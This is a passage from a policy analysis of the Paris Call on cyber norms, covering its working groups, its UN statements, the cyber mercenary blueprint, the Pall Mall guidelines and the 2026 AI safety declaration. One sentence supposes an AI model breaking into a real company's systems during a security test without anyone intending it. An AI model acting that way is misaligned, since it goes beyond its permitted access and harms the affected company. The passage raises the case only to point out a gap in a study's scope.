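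The last working group, on supply chain security, had more than 30 members from government, industry, universities and civil society, according to Kaspersky's *Paris Call Working Group 6* (2021). Kaspersky chaired it with Cigref, an association of large French companies and public administrations. They wanted to close the gap between existing advice and what organisations did, and the group produced a matrix of security actions for policymakers and industry.

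### Company influence and later use

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *When Corporate Interests and International Cyber Agreements Collide* opposes letting companies chair these groups, arguing that firms should not lead negotiations on rules meant to govern them. It compares the arrangement to putting Boeing or Northrop Grumman in charge of the American-Soviet nuclear arms talks of the 1970s.

The comparison overstates what the groups did, since they wrote advice that no government had to accept. But who chose the subjects and drafted the conclusions is still a real concern. Kaspersky co-chaired the work on supply chain security at a time when several governments distrusted its own products. Microsoft co-chaired the norms group, and the Tech Accord, which Microsoft had launched, chaired the group on UN participation.

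There is little sign that the 2021 reports were much used afterwards. The Forum does not cite any of them in its UN statements from July 2022, May and December 2023 or March 2024, where it would have been natural to do so. Companies may have used the supply-chain advice without saying so. Non-state participation remained on the agenda. The Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum at the UN Cyber Open-Ended Working Group* (2023) describes a March 2023 round table on it at France's mission to the UN.

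### The Forum's statements at the UN

The Forum was accredited to the second round of the UN's Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), the cyber negotiations open to all member states. It spoke there on behalf of itself and the Paris Call's community, though nothing suggests that the 1,200 supporters approved its statements in advance.

In July 2022 Barbier argued for involving non-state actors in projects from planning to completion, but accepted that some security matters were for governments alone. He called the development of international law the "exclusive prerogative of States". This was a careful position in a forum that included Russia, which had accused the Call of eroding the role of states. He suggested that non-state actors submit their own views on how international law applies in cyberspace, as a secondary aid to governments. He also suggested that a planned UN directory of emergency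 contacts could include some of them.

In May 2023 Barbier asked delegates to reaffirm that international law applies in full and then to work through particular cases, such as self-defence and the objects that humanitarian law specially protects. States could also put specific questions to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, or ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

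From late 2023 the statements concentrated on commercially sold hacking tools. In a March 2024 statement from the Paris Peace Forum (2024), Barbier asked states to publish their positions on what counts as responsible use of such tools and of hackers for hire. He argued that this would reduce misunderstandings and unwanted escalation.

### The cyber mercenary blueprint

The statements drew on a new Paris Call working group, which published a blueprint, *Taming the Cyber Mercenary Market*, in November 2023. The Paris Peace Forum (2023) sent it to the OEWG's secretariat the following month. The group defined cyber mercenaries as entities that sell mainly intrusive capabilities to governments or others for use against a third party. The definition excluded services that break into a system to improve the buyer's own security.

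Experts from the CyberPeace Institute, Microsoft, the French and British governments and several research institutes took part, some of them possibly as observers. They agreed on 12 measures by consensus, but taking part did not mean formally endorsing them. Under these measures, companies and governments should prohibit sales to non-state buyers. Governments should publish more about what they buy, consider blacklisting firms that violate human rights, and restrict the private work that former intelligence staff can take. Companies should improve how they handle reports of flaws in their products.

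The blueprint recommends that governments follow clear rules, including necessity and proportionality, when they use purchased tools. In this respect it is stricter than the 2018 declaration, whose nine principles do not limit states' own hacking. The group acknowledged in the introduction that some civil society organisations demanded an immediate moratorium on surveillance technology, but it did not adopt that stronger demand.

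EU Cyber Direct's *Countering cyber mercenaries* repeats many of the blueprint's recommendations as guidance for European governments. The Tech Accord also welcomed the blueprint, but one of its 12 measures was that companies should respect the Tech Accord's own principles.

The group invited supporters to report on their progress at the Forum's 2024 conference, and Barbier promised to reconvene it to study cases of responsible use. It is unclear whether supporters ever did report. *Cyber Mercenaries Decoded* (Rice, 2024) continued the analysis for the Forum. It proposed looking at the whole market, from finding software flaws to building and operating hacking tools, because attempts to define a "cyber mercenary" kept stalling. A definition from UN experts, for example, was broad enough to include firms that only test their clients' defences.

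Rice wrote that by June 2024 the Call's work had two long-term objectives, which were to counter the spread of commercial hacking tools and to protect the public core of the Internet. This was much narrower than the work of the 2021 groups, which had covered all nine principles.

### The Strategic Foresight Hub and its report on AI

In November 2024 the Forum created the Paris Call Strategic Foresight Hub to study how AI was affecting cybersecurity. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) reported the Hub's findings in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, which they wrote for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

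The Hub held five workshops between December 2024 and February 2025 with security companies, universities, international organisations and others. The Forum also surveyed the Call's community for four weeks and received 50 responses from 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. A third of the respondents rated their own expertise in AI as basic. The Call has about 1,200 supporters, so the survey is weak evidence of what supporters in general thought, and weaker still for those in Africa and Asia.

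Microsoft and the security companies Trend Micro and WithSecure contributed money and staff time, and all three are also listed as contributing organisations. Microsoft had been a strategic partner of the Forum since 2018.

Rice and Lindsey Curtet concluded that AI was unlikely to change the basic nature of cyber risk in the short term. Attackers' intentions and targets, and the damage they could do, would stay largely the same. But attacks would become faster and more frequent, and more people would be able to carry them out. Wider use of AI in defence could offset much of the added risk.

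From this they derived a five-step method for deciding whether a risk needs new rules. It starts with checking whether existing cybersecurity law, norms and cooperation already cover the risk or could be adapted to it. Governments would then concentrate new international efforts on severe risks that existing norms cannot deal with. Rice and Lindsey Curtet also recommended mandatory reporting and regular reviews of regulation. They thought AI governance concentrated too much on developers and too little on the people who misuse their products. That view suits sponsors that develop or sell AI products. It could still be right, but the report would have been more persuasive with other funders.

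Rice and Lindsey Curtet studied only deliberate misuse and excluded malfunctions, which also leaves a gap. Their study would not cover a case in which an AI model broke into a real company's systems during a security test without anyone intending it.

### Activity since February 2025

Little work under the Paris Call's name is visible after the AI report. Rice later moderated a discussion of the Pall Mall Process, the British-French effort to curb abuse of commercial hacking tools, after 21 states had signed its code of practice. EU Cyber Direct's announcement, *Tackling the issue of cyber mercenaries through the Pall Mall Process*, lists speakers from Microsoft, the CyberPeace Institute and the French foreign ministry, all of which had taken part in the 2023 working group. The discussion had the same subject and many of the same participants as that group, but the announcement presents it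 as part of the Pall Mall Process.

In August 2026 the Paris Peace Forum still had a page on the Paris Call, but the latest event it mentioned was the United States and the European Union joining in 2021. The page omits the 2023 blueprint and the 2025 report, so it may omit more recent work too. It is not clear whether the Forum did anything under the Call's name at its November 2026 conference. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which appeared that month, is a separate text.

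## Has the Paris Call changed cyber norms or behaviour?

The Paris Call could have affected how later norms are worded, which organisations help to make them, or how states and companies behave. Evidence of an effect on wording would be a later agreement that cites the Call or repeats a phrase that originated in it. To have affected participation, the Call must have helped companies and civil society groups gain access to talks that had excluded them.

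Any effect of the Paris Call on behaviour is the hardest to establish. Researchers would need to know how supporters behaved before and after they joined, and how similar non-supporters behaved over the same years. Governments keep most of that information secret.

### Outside assessments

The most favourable assessment is in a March 2021 brief that Bruno Lété wrote for the German Marshall Fund as part of its partnership with Microsoft. Lété called the Paris Call the best available tool for bringing a wide range of actors together. He was much less confident about its effect on behaviour, because compliance was voluntary, nobody monitored it, and there was no way to track whether the principles were making a difference. He based the brief partly on three off-the-record discussions with officials, companies and researchers in late 2020, so readers cannot tell who held which view.

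Bethan Saunders and Alex Cooper seem to agree with Lété in *Advancing Cyber Norms Unilaterally*, a January 2023 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. But their sentence calling the Call "arguably the best available tool" is nearly identical to his, so it is hardly an independent opinion. Their list of nine actions the United States could take to meet its commitments, one for each principle, is more useful. It suggests that the United States still had work to do on every principle more than a year after joining.

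*Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020) draws on a workshop of about three dozen officials, company representatives and researchers. The paper is fairly critical of the Call, although its publisher, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is a supporter of the Call. Some participants thought the Call continued a habit of putting words before action. Ruhl and colleagues expected its impact to stay limited until more great powers joined.

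They also wrote that a norms initiative can widen the group that endorses a norm or deepen understanding of the norm and adherence to it, and they placed the Call in the first category. Wider support might still affect conduct later, if governments begin to worry that staying outside will hurt their reputation. They cited the United States, which limited its use of landmines without joining the treaty that bans them.

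The United States' decision to join the Call in 2021 gives this argument some support, since its absence had become awkward. But according to the State Department, joining did not change US policy, so any reputational pressure seems to have produced little more than an endorsement.

### Repetition of existing norms

Much of the Paris Call's 2018 text was not new. In a 2019 Hebrew University analysis, Thibault Moulin compared it with earlier UN reports and found that they had already covered similar material on international law, human rights and supply chains. The Call's language on commercial theft resembled that of a 2015 agreement between China and the United States.

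Moulin did find some changes. The GGE had only noted certain humanitarian principles, such as distinction and proportionality, while the Call affirms that humanitarian law as a whole applies. He saw two real innovations in the Call, the role it gives companies throughout and the principle against hacking back.

According to Ruhl and colleagues, people involved in the Call answered the charge of repetition by saying that they had never intended it to replace other initiatives and that its purpose was to strengthen existing norms. This is a reasonable defence, since a norm that 20 government experts agreed on in private may well need a wider audience.

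The defence makes the Call's influence harder to trace, however. If a later agreement mentions supply chains or the public core of the Internet, the idea could have come from the GGE or the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. The principle on hacking back would be a better marker because it is more distinctive. But it closely follows France's own cyberdefence strategy, and it remains to be shown that any later agreement took it from the Call.

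### The diplomatic role of companies

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Tarah Wheeler, a cybersecurity researcher, published a critical essay in The Cipher Brief in May 2022. They objected to companies chairing working groups and argued that technology firms were choosing the words and concepts of the debate. They wanted State Department officials with technical expertise to represent the United States in such talks.

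They did not want governments to work alone. They described the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency run by states, as "moribund and ponderous" because it largely shuts out companies and civil society. Their complaint about who leads is weaker than it first appears, because they also wrote that the Call imposes obligations on its supporters, but it creates no legal obligations.

The co-chairs of the Paris Call working group on norms wrote that neither governments, industry nor civil society could deal with cyber threats alone. Two of the three co-chairs were companies, so they were also defending their own position. A more far-reaching argument, published by Normative Orders, a research centre in Frankfurt, is that private firms have a claim to set cyber norms, and perhaps an obligation, because the Internet is still largely unregulated and they have superior technical expertise.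 That expertise is a good reason to consult companies, but a poor one for letting them settle questions in which they have a commercial interest, such as who pays when insecure software causes damage.

*Unpacking cyber norms*, a 2018 article that predates the Call, treats Microsoft as a "norm entrepreneur", an actor that tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm, and examines how the company used lobbying and corporate diplomacy to do this.

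In *Developing and securing multilateral agreement on global cyber norms*, the consultancy DGA Group says that an unnamed technology company hired it to build support for a set of non-binding norms, and that the client hoped these would eventually become binding expectations. The firm says it drafted the norms, recruited a core coalition and ran a programme that "culminated in" the launch of the Paris Call. This is marketing material, and it does not identify any passage of the declaration as the firm's work. If the claim is accurate, though, corporate influence began well before the working groups that Schneier and Wheeler criticised.

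### Principle 9 and the UN talks

Under Principle 9, supporters promote international norms, most of which come from the UN. When the Call appeared in 2018, the UN was about to start two sets of negotiations on the same subject. The United States had sponsored a new 25-member Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and Russia had proposed the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG).

According to the German Marshall Fund, 40 countries endorsed a French-led plan in October 2020 to replace both groups with a Programme of Action, a more flexible UN forum that would divide cyber governance into smaller issues and act on those countries could agree on. China, Russia and the United States did not endorse it. The United States wanted states to wait for the existing groups to finish, while Russia wanted to renew the OEWG until 2025. The General Assembly's committee on security adopted both countries' resolutions,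 and Lété thought this left the French idea "on thin ice".

The GGE and the OEWG each agreed on a report in 2021, and a second OEWG then met until July 2025. By its final session, delegates generally accepted the idea of a permanent body and were arguing about its design. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) records the debate of 8 July. France presented its position as a continuation of its work on the Programme of Action. It wanted working groups that each drew on every part of the UN's cyber agenda, including norms, law and capacity building, to solve practical problems. The United States and the European Union supported this approach. Russia preferred groups for separate subjects, particularly international law.

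The Global Mechanism that followed has two such groups. One deals with new threats to critical infrastructure, and the other with the basic capacities countries need to protect it and to carry out what the UN has agreed. Neither is dedicated to international law. France therefore got a permanent body, with a design fairly close to the one it wanted.

It is much less clear that the Paris Call had anything to do with this. France led both the Call and the Programme of Action, so a similarity between them may only reflect French policy. The Call's working group favoured a permanent UN body in 2021, but many states already held that position. Digital Watch's summary of the July 2025 debate mentions the Programme of Action but not the Call, though this is only modest evidence against an effect because the summary covers a single afternoon.

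Access to UN cyber talks for companies and civil society is a fairer test of the Call's influence, because its supporters had asked for it directly. In December 2019 the first OEWG met industry, academics and civil society. Ruhl and colleagues describe this as the first time states had actively sought such input. The second OEWG later heard from the Paris Peace Forum, among others.

The main obstacle was a rule that allowed a single state to block an organisation from taking part. In July 2025, 42 countries backed a proposal by Canada and Chile to let a majority decide whether an organisation could take part when a state objected. China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Zimbabwe defended the existing rule, which they saw as a way to keep governments in control of the process. The Call had 81 state supporters at the last count, in April 2025, so at least 39 of them did not formally back the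 proposal. Some may have agreed with it without adding their names, but endorsing the Call's commitment to cooperation with companies did not oblige a government to press for companies' participation at the UN.

Governments continued to object to the accreditation of some non-state groups under the new body. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the body's first substantive session, held from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, prepared the summary with AI tools and warns that it may contain errors. States held a dialogue with non-state groups on the third day, but several organisations that wanted to take part had faced objections. Canada, Italy and Norway were among the delegations that raised the problem. Other states replied that the agreed rules permit objections and help keep the discussions from becoming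 political.

Companies and civil society groups have a regular opportunity to speak, but individual governments can still try to exclude particular organisations. The Call's supporters were among many who argued for broader access than this, and no evidence so far separates their influence from that of the others.

### Principle 5 and commercial hacking tools

The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in London in 2024, has produced the most concrete later work on the spread of malicious tools, the subject of Principle 5. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware that can infect a phone without its owner noticing.

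Its 2025 conference produced a code of practice for governments, which 27 states have now signed. The third conference, on 11 November 2026, adopted guidelines for the companies themselves, as described by Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. They ask firms that develop, sell or finance these tools to:

- vet their customers
- build in technical safeguards against misuse
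- maintain systems for monitoring and reporting abuse
- stop sales and support where there is a credible risk of serious misuse
- consider remedies for victims of human rights abuses

This is far more detailed than Principle 5, under which supporters agree only to "develop ways" of preventing the spread of harmful tools. Moulin complained in 2019 that the Call defined neither "malicious ICT tools" nor "harm", and that it left intelligence gathering unclear. The Pall Mall guidelines do not restrict intelligence gathering. The French foreign ministry said they do not call into question uses that states consider legitimate for national security, defence or fighting organised crime.

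The guidelines are also voluntary and carry no penalties. Any pressure to follow them would have to come from governments, which buy the tools and license their export. Only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed the guidelines, so at least 13 of the states that signed the 2025 code did not endorse them. The French ministry said that "a voluntary code is not, however, an optional code". Critics have doubted that the process can change the trade. Companies whose products had been linked to abuses did not attend the 2024 launch, and some participants in 2025 accused Britain and France of restricting other countries' access while promoting their own spyware industries, Martin reports.

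The Paris Call could plausibly have influenced these texts. Its working group on cyber mercenaries, which included British and French officials, published its blueprint shortly before the London launch, and several measures are similar, including the attention to governments as buyers. But governments were already dealing with spyware through export controls and other initiatives, and officials from the same two countries would be likely to bring similar ideas to both processes. The similarities and the shared participants therefore don't establish that the Call influenced the texts.

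### Supporters' conduct

A breach of the Paris Call is hard to define. If a government that supports the Call buys spyware and uses it against a journalist, it may violate human rights law, which the preamble reaffirms, and it funds a market that Principle 5 is meant to restrain. Yet the government could reply that it is still willing to work with others to limit the spread of such tools.

A clearer rule would still leave the problem of evidence. Ruhl and colleagues thought that states seemed to respect some widely endorsed norms, such as the one against tampering with financial data, but that others looked weaker, including the one against attacking critical infrastructure. Governments had publicly accused one another of violations in only a few of the worst cases, and had imposed real consequences even less often. Lété considered this lack of transparency the biggest obstacle to applying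 norms. He suggested that companies, which are often the first to respond to an attack, share more of what they know with governments.

The Call can do little about a supporter that others distrust, as Huawei's case shows. Some of the accusations against the company concerned stolen intellectual property, the subject of Principle 4. Participants in the 2019 workshop questioned Huawei's sincerity, and some asked whether the Call should vet organisations before admitting them. The accusations were made before Huawei joined, so they do not show that it broke a promise, and the Call has no means of investigating them.

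Good conduct is just as difficult to attribute to the Call. In 2019 Microsoft revealed that a group linked to Iran's government had targeted accounts associated with an American presidential campaign. The German Marshall Fund cites this as an example of a company raising public awareness, and it fits the Call's principle on elections. But Microsoft also had customers and a reputation to protect, and it could well have made the same announcement without the Call.

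### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Macron used the "Paris Call" name again on 9 November 2026, when he hosted a meeting on advanced AI at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a separate declaration that, like the 2018 Call, both states and companies signed. The Élysée's published version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists earlier efforts it builds on, including the G7's Hiroshima process and the safety commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but not the 2018 Call.

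Official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave six states, ten companies and four civil society groups on the day, and noted that the list was still being updated. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gave nine of each for states and companies:

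- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs

The Dutch list leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list, and has no civil society groups, with no reason given for either difference. At least seven of the nine states also support the 2018 Call, as does Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

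The new text asks more of companies than the old one did.

| Subject | Paris Call, 2018 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Work with others to strengthen security throughout a product's life | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Disclosure | Encouragement to report software flaws responsibly | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks |
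| Outside testing | No provision | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Control of own systems | No provision | Have the means to shut models down, including during training and internal use |
| Internal oversight | No provision | Work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight |

Several of these commitments are specific enough for an outsider to check. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a model's known risks, whereas it is hard to judge whether a company has been willing to cooperate on product security. However, developers accept outside testing only where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with their existing arrangements, which gives them considerable room to decide when it applies.

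CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. For example, it commits developers to being able to shut down a model but does not say what the model would have to do, or be capable of doing, before they should shut it down. Enforcement depends on national authorities, whose rules vary by country.

The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they build the repository, outsiders will be able to compare what different developers have tested and found. The 2018 Call never provided a similar way to compare its own supporters.
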